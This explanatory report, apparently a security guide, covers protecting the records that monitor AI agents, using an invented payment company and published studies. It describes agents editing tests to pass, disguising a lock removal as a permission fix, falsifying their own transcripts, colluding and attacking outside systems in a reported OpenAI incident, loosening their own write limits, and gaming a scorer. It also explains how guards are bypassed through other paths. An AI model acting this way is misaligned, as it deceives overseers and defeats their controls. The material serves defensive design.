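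Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked, even about the honest parts of the job, so their silence about the cheat isn't good evidence of concealment. Still, without a request for a report, almost nobody relying on the work would have learned about the cheat from the agent.

Asking the agent for a reason before each action also works fairly well. Bobadilla and colleagues built a system that runs a tool call only if the agent gives a reason for it. In 44 of 49 runs, the agent disclosed the cheat in its reasons. In three of the other five, it edited a test and gave a reason that described only the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." A reviewer who read only that sentence could easily miss that the agent was about to change the test.

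An automated reviewer can also accept a misleading explanation. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to find the cheats in their transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In one missed case, the reviewer accepted Opus 4.1's claim that code contradicting its task was there for "backward compatibility", which means keeping older programs working.

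One of Lim and Neo's sessions falls between disclosure and concealment. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a lock on a file as a deliberate protection and removed it, but described the step as restoring a permission. Over the next sixty messages, it didn't mention the unlocking or lock the file again. The log contained everything the user needed, but it read like routine maintenance.

The invented company should ask its agent for a report at the end of each job, and ask specifically whether it changed any records. If the agent admits to a change, the company knows where to look. A report of no changes is weaker evidence because the agent wrote it, so the company should compare it with a log that the agent can't edit.

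### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In the studies so far, agents mostly cheated in simple ways and admitted it when asked. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 show that agents can go much further. The company was running internal models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through known weaknesses. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Before the attack, the agents put much of their joint effort into fooling the program that scored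 their work. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. They researched ways to falsify the transcripts, and some succeeded. METR found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A transcript is reference data if a monitor or reviewer judges the agent by it, so this is direct evidence that agents can corrupt the record of their own actions without an outside attacker.

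The 7% is not a rate for agents in general. METR's analysis covers only agents that had used the message board, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and ran without the safeguards it applies to its products.

Ghosh looked for the same behavior in 40 runs where Sonnet could have edited the transcript of its own session, and found none. For half of the tasks, the instructions named the file and explained that a reviewer would read it. But 40 runs can't rule out occasional tampering. If the true rate were 7%, a set of 40 runs would still show no tampering about one time in 18. Ghosh also notes that Sonnet never looked at the file, so the runs don't show what it would do if it noticed the opportunity.

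OpenAI has disclosed attempts on other records too. According to its technical report, from 9 July an agent placed its own material under a trusted name in a store that supplied software to the company's test machines. This corrupted the record, and the next machine to request that software could have run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that this activity targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models, but didn't ultimately affect the records those systems review. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert that day, ten days after the agent began its attempt on the software store, and the company then stopped the evaluations. An owner who relies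 on noticing a false record before anything uses it may not notice it in time.

### What coding results can't show about payments

Nearly all of these rates describe what an agent does after something blocks it. To estimate the number of incidents, a company also needs to know how often its records block an honest action. Suppose out-of-date records stop 20 of the invented company's genuine payments each month, or 240 a year. If its agent behaved like Terra or DeepSeek under an explicit rule, it might never try to get around the block. If it behaved like Kimi, it would try about 31 times a year. The test-editing rates for Mistral and Qwen would give about 4 and 16 altered records a year. The company can't determine from the studies which of these figures to use.

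The researchers had also deliberately made the benchmark tests wrong, so an agent that edits one is often repairing a bad record, though against instructions. An agent may well be less willing to falsify a record it has reason to think is true, and a supplier's account on file is usually correct. But a forged invoice could persuade the agent that the file needs correcting.

The difference in setting could raise or lower the rates. Programmers routinely change tests, so a coding agent may treat this as acceptable, whereas few people would consider it normal for the person paying an invoice to rewrite the supplier's bank details. Developers also often reward coding agents for passing tests, which could teach them to pass by any available means, and an office agent built on the same model might carry over that habit. None of the studies tested these guesses.

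The company could get a better estimate by testing its own agent. It would set up a copy of the payment system with invented suppliers, let an out-of-date account number block a genuine invoice, and leave the record where the agent can edit it. A log that the agent can't edit should capture every attempted change to the record, including failed attempts and changes the agent later reverses. The company should also count requests that the agent altered to fit the record, and ask the agent for a report at the end of each run.

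If the agent's true rate of attempts were 1%, 300 independent runs would include at least one attempt about 95% of the time. So 300 runs without an attempt would be decent evidence that the rate is below 1% for that model, those instructions and that kind of block. The company would have to repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions, since one added sentence cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 tasks to 1.

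## Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

Clear instructions can make an agent try to alter a record less often, but they can't rule it out. The invented company therefore also has to block any attempts. The table lists five kinds of barrier from weakest to strongest, using the agent's payment limit of 50,000 euros as the record to protect.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs | How failure shows |
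|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to change the limit | Edits by an agent that follows the instruction | Every write path | A few sentences, and sometimes worse work | Only in a log of changes |
| A guard inside the agent's own program | Edits through the tools it covers | Other tools, especially a command line | Some engineering, and refusals of honest changes | The limit changes with no matching entry in the guard's log |
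| A read-only copy enforced by the operating system | Edits by any program the agent runs under its own account | Administrator rights, and whatever updates the copy | Setup on every machine, and copies that go out of date | "Permission denied" errors, or nothing at all if the protection never started |
| A separate service with its own credentials | Edits by anything on the agent's machine | Stolen credentials, and actions that bypass the service | Another system to run, which can stop work when it fails | The service's own log |
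| A record held by another organization | Edits by anyone who controls only the company's systems | Stolen logins, and the other organization's mistakes | Fees, delays and dependence | The other organization's notices, if anyone reads them |

This order assumes the company sets up each barrier properly. If the agent can find an administrator's password for the separate service, the service may protect the limit no better than an instruction would.

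### Prompts compared with a check on writing

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) directly compares the two weakest barriers. It studies Dispach, software for running agents that gives each agent a tool for changing its own settings. A user asked one agent to create a file in the user's home directory. The agent had no permission to write there, so it added the directory to its own list of writable locations and then wrote the file.

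Their check, which they call a containment floor, runs inside the settings tool just before it saves a change. The agent may change settings that give it abilities, such as its schedule or its list of enabled tools. It may not change six settings that limit it:

- the directories it may write to
- the people who may send it messages
- the network address where other programs can reach it
- the source of the token that callers must present
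- the list of forbidden commands
- the switch that blocks changes after the agent has read untrusted material

The check blocks these changes even when the owner asks for them in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message reached the agent. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the settings file directly. The tool also blocks changes to any setting that isn't on its allowlist, so the agent can't change a setting that developers add later unless someone adds it to the list.

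The researchers wrote 18 requests. Six named a protected setting and asked the agent to change it. Another six described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and changing a protected setting was the shortest way to achieve it. The last six asked for legitimate changes that should succeed. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings, because in early trials without that permission the main model had changed nothing.

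Before calling any model, Hossain and Mahmud confirmed that each protected setting could change when the check was off. They counted attempts from the requests the tool received and successes from the saved file, and ignored what the agent said it had done. This table gives the successful changes by the main model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Defense | Requests describing a goal | Requests naming the setting |
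|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the six settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the six effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check on writing | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests phrased in the same terms as the prompt. Forbidding changes to a named setting didn't stop the model from changing it when the user asked for the effect of the change. Using both prompts worked better but still didn't prevent every change. The invented company could easily have this problem if its instructions forbade edits to the vendor master file and an employee asked the agent to "sort out this supplier's details so the invoice goes through".

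The check blocked every attempt to change a protected setting across 167 cases, which included a second, much smaller model and a version whose tool descriptions named the protected settings. The code guarantees that result, so the number of attempts better shows whether the check was needed. The models tried in 65 of the 167 cases. On the main model, legitimate changes succeeded in 42 of 67 cases with the check and 21 of 36 without it, so the check didn't noticeably obstruct them. In a brief trial, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 15 attempts in 24 cases, and none succeeded.

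The success rates are rough because the 36 cases in each cell are repeats of only six requests. A bug in Dispach also put the user's message after the agent's tool calls from the second step of each turn onwards, which may have affected later attempts.

The check's most important limit is that it covers only one tool. An agent with a command line can rewrite the settings file directly, and the check allows the agent to turn the command line on. In a further test, the small model saved no protected setting in 17 cases but enabled the command line in five of them. Hossain and Mahmud say that anyone relying on the check must not give the agent a command line.

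### What a rules file adds

Software teams often put their instructions in a rules file, a page of text that a coding agent reads along with the project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents. It also tested three of them in situations that encouraged breaking a rule, such as when a service refused a request and the project's documents described a forbidden way around it.

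A gate blocked and logged every forbidden request the agents made. They made such requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the file and two with it, which is too few to show whether the file made a difference. An error in Dhuri's script also kept the gate on in most of the runs meant to test the file alone.

With the file, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. One rule in the file called for idempotency keys, codes that stop a server from processing the same request twice. Another rule was to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't include such keys. Only Codex CLI added them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri wrote those tests to favor the task over the conflicting rule, so the score would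 have been different if they had favored the rule.

The company should still tell its agent not to edit supplier records, since a plain rule greatly reduced attempts in some earlier experiments. It should keep the rule short, check it for conflicts with the agent's other instructions, and not rely on it to protect the records.

### Guards that cover one path

A guard inside the agent's program can check only the operations that pass through it, and agents are good at finding ones that don't. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that weren't allowed to use the git command, which manages versions of code, and called the same functions from a Python script instead. A list of forbidden commands would have to include every such substitute.

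Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit the same files either with its built-in tools or by running commands. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, permission rules work inside the Claude Code program, while a separate sandbox restricts commands at the level of the operating system. A restriction on one of these routes doesn't automatically apply to the other.

The same mistake is possible in payments. A guard on the "update supplier" tool would miss a change the agent made by uploading a spreadsheet to the master file's import folder. The company can find such changes by regularly comparing the record's edit history with the guard's log and looking for edits that are missing from the log.

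### Read-only files and administrator settings

The operating system can block a write no matter which program attempts it, so the block applies to a Python script as well as an editing tool. This is a much stronger barrier, provided it is running and covers everything the agent uses.

How much protection Claude Code's sandbox gives depends on its settings. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it, unless someone has set Claude Code to exit instead. The agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, sometimes without asking the user, but an administrator can disable these retries. One option lets commands write anywhere while still restricting their network access. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit Claude Code's settings and give itself wider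 access on the next run.

A company can close the gap between the two paths by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. As Anthropic notes in its comparison of sandboxes, this also puts the built-in file tools inside the boundary. The agent can still change files in any project folder that the company makes writable there, including any allowlist that a monitor reads from that folder.

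Claude Code has managed settings for rules that developers shouldn't be able to override. The basic version is a file in a protected system folder on each computer, such as /etc/claude-code/ on Linux. Its values take priority over the developer's own settings and the project's.

Anthropic says that any developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the file. An agent that can use those rights could presumably edit it too. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, but a false version could remain in effect until the next restore.

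Even when the file is protected, developers can by default add their own entries to some allowlists, including the list of approved actions. An administrator who wants only the managed list to apply has to turn on a separate lock. The company's inventory should therefore record the list that Claude Code actually applies, which may be longer than the one in the protected file.

### Separate services

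A separate service can hold the record on another machine, under an account that the agent can't use. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes its author's research system of the same name. The system's agents work on problems whose answers a program can check, and the system may propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. But anything that would let an agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel, a part of the system that the agents can't write to.

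Each agent works in a fresh container. The kernel never places its scoring programs, hidden test data or credentials there. When the agent finishes, the kernel scores the agent's solution in another container and uses its own record of the agent's tool calls, not the agent's account of them. The kernel rejects any proposed change that alters even one byte of its own files.

Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a container but didn't search the agents' histories systematically, so the rate of such attempts wasn't measured. The agents exploited weak scoring rules four times. In one task, they had to build a working neural network with as few parameters (adjustable numbers) as possible. After two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with one parameter. It had written four others into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. Keeping the scorer out of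 the agents' reach protected it from changes but didn't stop them from exploiting its weak rules.

The invented company's agent could find a similar weakness without touching the policy store. A manager has to approve any payment above 25,000 euros. If the rule allows part payments, the agent could pay a 48,000-euro invoice in two payments of 24,000 euros without approval. The company could prevent this by applying the threshold to the invoice total.

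Terok, a system built by Vyskočil and colleagues, lets a coding agent install software and run any command inside a container. A firewall, a password store and a private copy of the code repository stay outside the container. The agent's changes go to the private copy, and a person decides which of them go into the main repository. If the company kept its tool allowlist in code, the agent could edit only the copy of the list in the private repository.

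The password store also lets an agent use a service that requires a key without seeing the key, which the agent could leak. Terok adds the real key to the agent's requests after they leave the container. The company would still have to restrict which requests receive a key, because otherwise the agent could use an administrator's rights without seeing the key.

Vyskočil and colleagues don't report tests of how well Terok resists attack. They assume that the host computer and the container software are secure, and they admit that people may find it hard to spot harmful changes that an agent has tried to hide.

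### Rules in a cloud policy service

Companies can also rent a separate policy store. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made one generally available in March 2026. Its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), says security teams can set the store's rules without changing the agent's code. The rules sit in a policy engine attached to a gateway, which intercepts each tool call and allows or denies it based on the engine's decision. According to AWS, once a company attaches an engine, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, but it covers only the calls that pass through it.

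AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes the service's two roles, or sets of permissions. The gateway uses one to read the engine's configuration and request decisions. Administrators use the other, a management role, to create, change and delete rules. AWS advises companies to keep the two roles separate so that someone who takes over the gateway's role can't also rewrite the rules. A further permission controls who may write rules that apply to every gateway instead of one.

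The only people who can edit the rules are therefore those who can use the management role or give its permissions to another account. In AWS's example, that role can also update and delete the gateways. The company should probably treat this as a way to change the rules, because replacing a gateway could leave calls unchecked even if every rule stays the same.

If the gateway's role lacks the permissions it needs, the gateway denies every tool call, which people will notice quickly. But in a test mode that only records decisions, one missing permission causes a silent failure, which the company may discover only after switching to enforcement. The company should therefore regularly send a forbidden request through the gateway and check that the gateway refuses it.

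Some rules can depend on earlier steps, such as a rule that requires an approval before a transfer. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these rules are based on what has happened in the same session. They would miss the attack through the supplier portal, because its steps are spread across jobs on two different days.

This service protects only the rules, so the company would still have to keep the agent from editing the master file.

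### Records held by another organization

A company can go further and let another organization hold the record. For example, its bank might keep a list of accounts the company may pay. Then neither the agent nor the company's server administrators could change the list from inside the company's systems.

But someone must still be able to request changes, and a thief can use that person's login, as in the 2018 Defense Department theft. Moving a record to another organization helps most when that organization also independently checks a change before accepting it.

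Claude Code has a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic's servers can hold a company's managed settings. Anthropic says only the company's Owners and Primary Owners may edit them. The audit log records the account and device behind each change, and references to the old and new values. Each copy of Claude Code fetches the settings when it starts and checks for updates every hour.

The program on the developer's computer still has to apply the fetched settings. Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that users of unmanaged computers can bypass it without administrator rights. For instance, Claude Code skips the fetch if the user has pointed it at a different model provider. Someone can also edit the saved copy, though the edit lasts only until the next successful fetch. For companies that need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends settings enforced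 by the operating system. Storing a record remotely gives little protection if the monitor acts on a local copy that the agent can edit.

### Who reads, writes and grants

The invented company can now decide what each identity may do. It moves the tool allowlist from the code repository to the policy store and stops the gateway engineers from editing the supplier data directly. The agent's support login can still correct addresses on the supplier portal, but not bank accounts.

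| Record | Who reads it | Who writes it | Who can grant either right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor master file | Clerks; the 02:00 copying program | Clerks; the 01:00 program that copies portal profiles | Finance system administrator |
| Gateway's copy of the file | The gateway | The 02:00 copying program | Platform administrator |
| Rules, payment limits and tool allowlist in the policy store | The gateway; two policy editors in finance | The two policy editors | Platform administrator |
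| Monitor's log | Internal auditors | The gateway, which can only add entries | Head of internal audit |

The agent is not in the table. It can ask the gateway to make a payment, and the gateway can allow the payment, block it or pass it to a person. Each program has its own account, because a shared account would give the gateway the copying program's write access.

The agent should not be able to read the master file. After the April theft, the real supplier's invoice listed account 4471, while the file contained the thief's account, 9026. An agent that could see the file might put 9026 in its request to get the invoice paid. The request would then match the file, the thief would get the money, and nobody would see a warning. For the same reason, when the gateway refuses a payment, it should report that the accounts differ but not give the number on file.

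Hiding won't suit every record. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding the tests made agents worse at honest tasks. The company can tell its agent the payment limit, since knowing the limit helps it pass large invoices to a person straight away.

The administrators in the last column can still usually grant themselves any right they can grant others. The company can't remove that power entirely, but it can record every grant in a log that those administrators can't edit.

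The company should then test the table in a copy of the system. It first makes each forbidden change with an authorized account, to prove that the change is possible. It then tries the same change with the agent's account, through every tool the agent has. Without the first test, the company could mistake a refusal caused by a misspelled field name for a working restriction.

### Letting agents tighten their own limits

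One objection is that agents need to adjust their own permissions. A coding agent may have to install software or turn on a tool halfway through a job, and waiting for a person to approve each change would make it much less useful. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that most developers would eventually click "allow all" if an agent asked them to confirm every step.

One safeguard is to let an agent tighten its limits but not loosen them. The same principle applies when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-designed system as one where authority can only narrow as it passes from a person to an agent and then to that agent's helpers.

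The tool that saves the change would then have to know which direction is tighter, and sometimes it can't. Hossain and Mahmud refused every new value for five of their six protected settings, partly for this reason. The company can avoid the problem by keeping two lists. If *O* is the set of actions the owner permits and *A* is the set the agent permits itself, the monitor allows only

*O* ∩ *A*,

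the actions that appear in both. Whatever the agent writes in *A*, it can never gain an action that is missing from *O*. For payments, the effective limit is the lower of the owner's 50,000 euros and the agent's own figure. Claude Code treats a few managed settings this way. A developer can set a lower cap on the model's effort than the administrator did, but not a higher one.

Some changes that look like restrictions actually loosen control. Removing a supplier from the permitted list restricts the agent, but removing one from a list of suppliers that need an extra check gives it more freedom. Claude Code has a documented example involving hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points and can include a company's security checks. When Claude Code can't read a setting's value, it usually assumes the strictest one. Anthropic makes an exception for the setting that turns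 off all hooks, because it would also turn off the company's own. If Claude Code can't read that value, it ignores it and shows a warning.

Giving an agent a new ability can also loosen its existing limits, as the command line did in Hossain and Mahmud's tests. The company should treat a request for a new tool as a request to loosen those limits unless somebody has worked out which records the tool can reach.

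### Fresh authorization after a change

Tighten-only rules don't help when an agent legitimately needs more access, or when its developers replace its model. One proposal would require fresh authorization whenever the agent's configuration changes, since the person who trusted the old version may not want to give the new one the same rights.

The company could implement this in four steps:

1. The system that installs the agent computes a fingerprint of its model version, instructions, tools and settings. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of these files changes.
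2. Someone in finance authorizes that fingerprint to propose payments, and the policy store records the decision.
3. The gateway compares the fingerprint of the running agent with the authorized one before each payment.
4. If they differ, the gateway blocks payments until someone authorizes the new version.

The agent must not supply its own fingerprint, because it could repeat the old one. The method can't detect changes outside the listed files, such as a model provider's update that keeps the same version name.

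Anthropic says that when a company changes centrally held settings that could run commands or redirect network traffic, developers using Claude Code in interactive sessions must approve the new settings before they take effect. Claude Code saves the approval and asks again if those settings change. In an automated run, where it can't show the question, it applies the settings for that run without approval. The invented company's payment agent normally runs with nobody watching, so it should instead stop and wait for approval.

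A machine can do part of the review. The Infinity Machine tests every change to its own prompts and tools before using it. The kernel checks which files the change touches, measures performance on two sets of tasks, and rejects changes that raise costs by more than half. A person has to review any change that improves performance by a suspiciously large amount. Ganesan reports only one change that the system wrote for itself and put through the full test. The test took 57 minutes and cost $8.22, and the kernel rejected the change because it doubled the running cost.

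The main drawback for the company would be delay. It makes about 15 payments an hour in an eight-hour day. If it changed the agent ten times a month and each authorization took an hour, about 150 payments a month would be delayed. It could avoid most of these delays by authorizing each new version before switching to it. Changes that only tighten the agent's limits could take effect at once.

Combining the two replies has some theoretical support. Hossain and Mahmud cite a 2026 proof by Zhang and Zhang that a ceiling set by the user holds if the system checks every action. An agent could then change freely below the ceiling, and a person would have to make a decision only when the ceiling needed to rise. The proof can't help if an action bypasses the check or someone sets the ceiling too high.

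### When the store is down

The further a record is from the agent, the more often the monitor may be unable to reach it. If the monitor fails closed, blocking any action it can't check, legitimate work stops too. If the policy store were unavailable for 1% of working hours, about 25 of the company's 2,500 monthly payments would be late, and a single four-hour outage would delay about 60. Most suppliers can probably wait until the afternoon, but a delay could be much more serious when an agent manages hospital supplies or restarts failed servers.

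Failing open does no harm until someone takes advantage of it. If the gateway allowed payments whenever it couldn't reach the policy store, anyone able to interrupt the connection could turn the monitor off without changing a record. The agent might do this by accident, by sending so many requests that the store stopped responding.

Claude Code's documentation shows that "fail closed" can involve several separate decisions. If the program can't fetch a company's settings at startup, it normally uses the last saved copy, or starts without the settings if the computer has never fetched them. An administrator can require a successful fetch instead, but then developers can't start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

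The file-based settings work differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses to start if the file isn't valid JSON, but starts normally if the file is missing. It also starts without the file's rules if the operating system denies it permission to read the file and no other administrator source supplies a policy. An administrator who tried to protect the rules by letting only the machine's administrator account read the file could therefore disable them.

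If Claude Code can't read the list of forbidden actions in the managed settings, it also ignores the list of permitted actions until someone fixes the problem. This rule is worth copying. An administrator may have permitted a broad category only because the forbidden list excluded the dangerous cases, so applying the permitted list alone could be worse than applying neither.

A saved copy of the rules with an age limit is a reasonable compromise for the invented company. During an outage, the gateway could keep using the last confirmed copy for four hours, but only for payments below 5,000 euros to accounts the company has paid before. All other payments would wait. The saved copy needs the same protection as the original, and the company has to accept that a permission it withdrew just before the outage might still work for those four hours.

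The company should also prepare for repairs. AWS lets companies encrypt their rules with a key they control, but if the key becomes unusable, administrators can't read the rules in the normal way. AWS advises granting some limited viewing permissions in advance so that administrators can still see which rules exist. The company should practice the recovery while everything works. If an outage leaves suppliers unpaid, someone is likely to suggest turning off the monitor, so the company should decide in advance who may do that and for how long.

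## Approving legitimate changes to the records

Suppliers switch banks, managers leave and companies raise their spending limits, so a record that nobody can change soon goes out of date and causes the monitor to block legitimate actions.

A slow approval step can do similar damage. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes AI agents that check the identity of people applying for credit in the United States. The lender's compliance team abolished an extra check for applicants with high credit scores. The agents received the new policy automatically but couldn't use it until a person approved it, so they kept applying the abolished check. Internal auditors noticed this, not the system's own monitoring. The proposed fix keeps the human approval but gives each policy an effective date and sends affected cases to a person while a new version is waiting for approval. The invented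 company could likewise send a supplier's invoices to a person while a change to the supplier's bank details is pending.

### One procedure for every route

A change to a supplier's bank account could go through six steps:

1. Someone submits a request that states the old account, the new account and the reason.
2. A clerk phones the supplier, using contact details the company held before the request arrived.
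3. A second person compares the request with the clerk's record of the call, and approves or rejects the change.
4. The company notifies the old contact, and the change waits for a fixed time.
5. The new account takes effect, and the log stores both account numbers and the name of everyone involved.
6. The company notifies the old contact again.

An agent can prepare the request, but it shouldn't carry out or record any of the later steps.

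The approval procedure has to cover every way the file can be changed. A policy of the University of Wisconsin System (2019) requires an independent check when staff make a change for a supplier, but when suppliers edit their own details online, it only makes them responsible for protecting their passwords. The invented company's supplier portal also lacked an independent check.

Accounting software can require approval for changes to vendor bank records. Sparkrock's *Vendor bank account change requests* describes an approval workflow that blocks direct edits to these records, and Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* describes one that lets a company choose which fields need approval. Anyone who can switch off the workflow or remove a field from it can bypass approval, so those settings need the same protection as the records themselves.

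### Which number to call

The impostor who phoned the Defense Department in 2018 shows why the company has to place the confirmation call itself. The University of Wisconsin System accepts a phone number from its own records, from an invoice it paid before the request, or from a web search, but not one that came with the request. The clerk must record what they did and when, whom they spoke to, and whether that person confirmed the change.

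A web search is probably the weakest of the accepted methods. Richardson (2026), in *AP Fraud Bootcamp*, warns that thieves plant false contact details on suppliers' real websites. They also phone suppliers in advance to learn the answers a clerk will ask for. Some send the request from the supplier's own mailbox, within an old conversation, so the clerk sees no need to call.

Calling the number on file is a better way to confirm a change than calling a number given in the request, unless a thief has already changed the one on file. CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* describes a theft that began with a change to contact details. In December 2024, the thief submitted a contact form in the name of a supplier's real employee, but with a personal email address. A city employee approved it without asking the supplier, which gave the thief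 access to the supplier's account in Workday. The thief then asked to change the supplier's bank account, and two more employees approved the change in February. The city sent two payments totaling $1.52 million and recovered only the second, which was $721,236.

Three people approved parts of this fraud, and the city's policy didn't require any of them to phone the supplier. An email to the new contact would have reached the thief. So a change of contact details needs the full procedure too, and the clerk should call a number that has been on file for some time, perhaps six months. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster digital banking security* describes a similar safeguard that Singapore's banks agreed to. When someone asks to change a customer's phone number or email address, the bank notifies the customer at the existing one.

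The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Risk Advisory Electronic Vendor Fraud* (2020) lists warning signs that would justify a longer review, including several requests about one account (the Baltimore thief sent several), changes to more than one field, and a move to a foreign bank.

Some honest suppliers will have no old contact that works. In the credit deployment, about one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, often because they had lost access to an old email address, and the lender decided that a separate route for them would cost too much. A company can't refuse to pay a supplier because its old contacts no longer work. But a thief will also say that the old number no longer works, so the route for these exceptions should be slower than the normal one. For example, it could require a letter to the supplier's registered address and a visit from the buyer who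 deals with that supplier.

Graphite Connect's *How to Complete a Bank Change Approval* describes a system that asks a second authorized person at the supplier to confirm each bank change. It makes an exception for small firms that don't have a second authorized person, directing them to customer support. Support staff then have to turn away anyone who pretends to be a small firm.

New suppliers are another exception. The University of Wisconsin System doesn't require an independent check for them, so a thief who can't alter an existing record could create a new one instead. Richardson recommends calling new suppliers too, and calling again after payment to confirm that the money arrived.

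### What the second person sees

The Queensland Audit Office's *Strengthening your internal controls against emerging fraud risks* recommends that two people approve every change to the supplier file. The second person adds little protection if they see only an agent's summary, such as "supplier confirmed, documents in order". For a change of bank details, they need to see the original request, the old and new account numbers, and the clerk's own record of the call to the supplier, on a screen whose contents the agent can't edit. If there is no record of a call, the software should block approval.

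People also approve things they have understood. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action plainly, including any recipient or amount. The 34 people who decided on every action approved the seven overreaching ones 40% of the time. One of the seven was a fairly harmless call to an airport, which 88% allowed. They approved the other six, which included reading private messages and deleting a file, 32% of the time.

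A clerk responsible for company money may well be more careful than someone in an 11-minute online study. But the study also suggests that writing rules in advance doesn't help if the rules leave the decision open. Another 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions that came back to them, and blocked less overall than the group that had no rules. "No bank change without a recorded call" is a better rule than "ask the finance manager", because it sets a condition before the request arrives.

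### One approval is not a new rule

Approving one action must not alter a standing rule. Suppose a supplier's bank account is frozen, and after a call the finance director approves a single payment of 3,000 euros to another account. The system should make that payment and leave the master file unchanged. If it also saves the new account, or offers a "don't ask again" button, the approval becomes a way to change the records without the waiting period.

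*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A system shouldn't treat them as a wish to automate that decision. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex already distinguish a one-off approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer. Yan cites Janus, an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

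An approval should name the exact action it covers. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) accept an approval only if it came before the action and matches the action's session, identifier, tool and inputs. Approval to send Alice a particular email doesn't cover a changed message or a different recipient.

Refusals have the same limit. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. To forbid something permanently, the finance department has to put a rule in the policy store.

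### How long to wait

A waiting period gives the real supplier time to object, so it helps only if the supplier hears about the change. After the theft, Baltimore introduced compulsory phone calls, automatic alerts and a 48-hour wait. The wait alone would hardly have delayed the thief, because the false account was in place by 19 February and the first payment went out on the 21st. The city learned of the fraud on 13 March, after the thief's bank had raised the alarm.

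IOFM's *Vendor Banking Change* (2025), from a membership organization for accounts-payable staff, told someone who asked about a 30-day hold that there is no standard waiting period. Cryptocurrency exchanges publish how long customers must wait before they can withdraw to a newly added address. Gemini's *What is Withdrawal Protection* and Coinbase's *How does whitelisting in the address book work* describe optional protections that include this wait. Coinbase's *How to turn on/off address whitelisting* says that customers of its international exchange can turn on the allowlist of approved addresses immediately but must wait to turn it off.

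Singapore's banks have two waiting periods. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes one that follows the activation of a digital security token, which customers use to authorize transactions. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains the other. For supplier payments in Massachusetts, the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *An expected payment did not arrive in my bank account* describes a gap after a bank change.

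| Organization | What triggers the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore banks | Activating a digital security token | 12 hours |
| Singapore banks | Transfers that rapidly drain a personal account of S$50,000 or more | 24 hours |
| Coinbase International Exchange | Turning the allowlist off | 24 hours |
| Coinbase Exchange (May 2024) | Adding an address, or turning the allowlist off | 48 hours |
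| Baltimore | Changing a supplier's bank account | 48 hours |
| Massachusetts | Changing a supplier's bank account | 5 days |
| Gemini | Adding an address, or turning the protection off | 7 days |

The delay on turning off an allowlist matters as much as the delay on adding an address, because without it a thief would turn the allowlist off first. On Coinbase Exchange, new addresses work immediately for the first eight hours after a customer turns the allowlist on. This makes the allowlist easier to set up, but it also lets a thief who is already in the account add an address without waiting.

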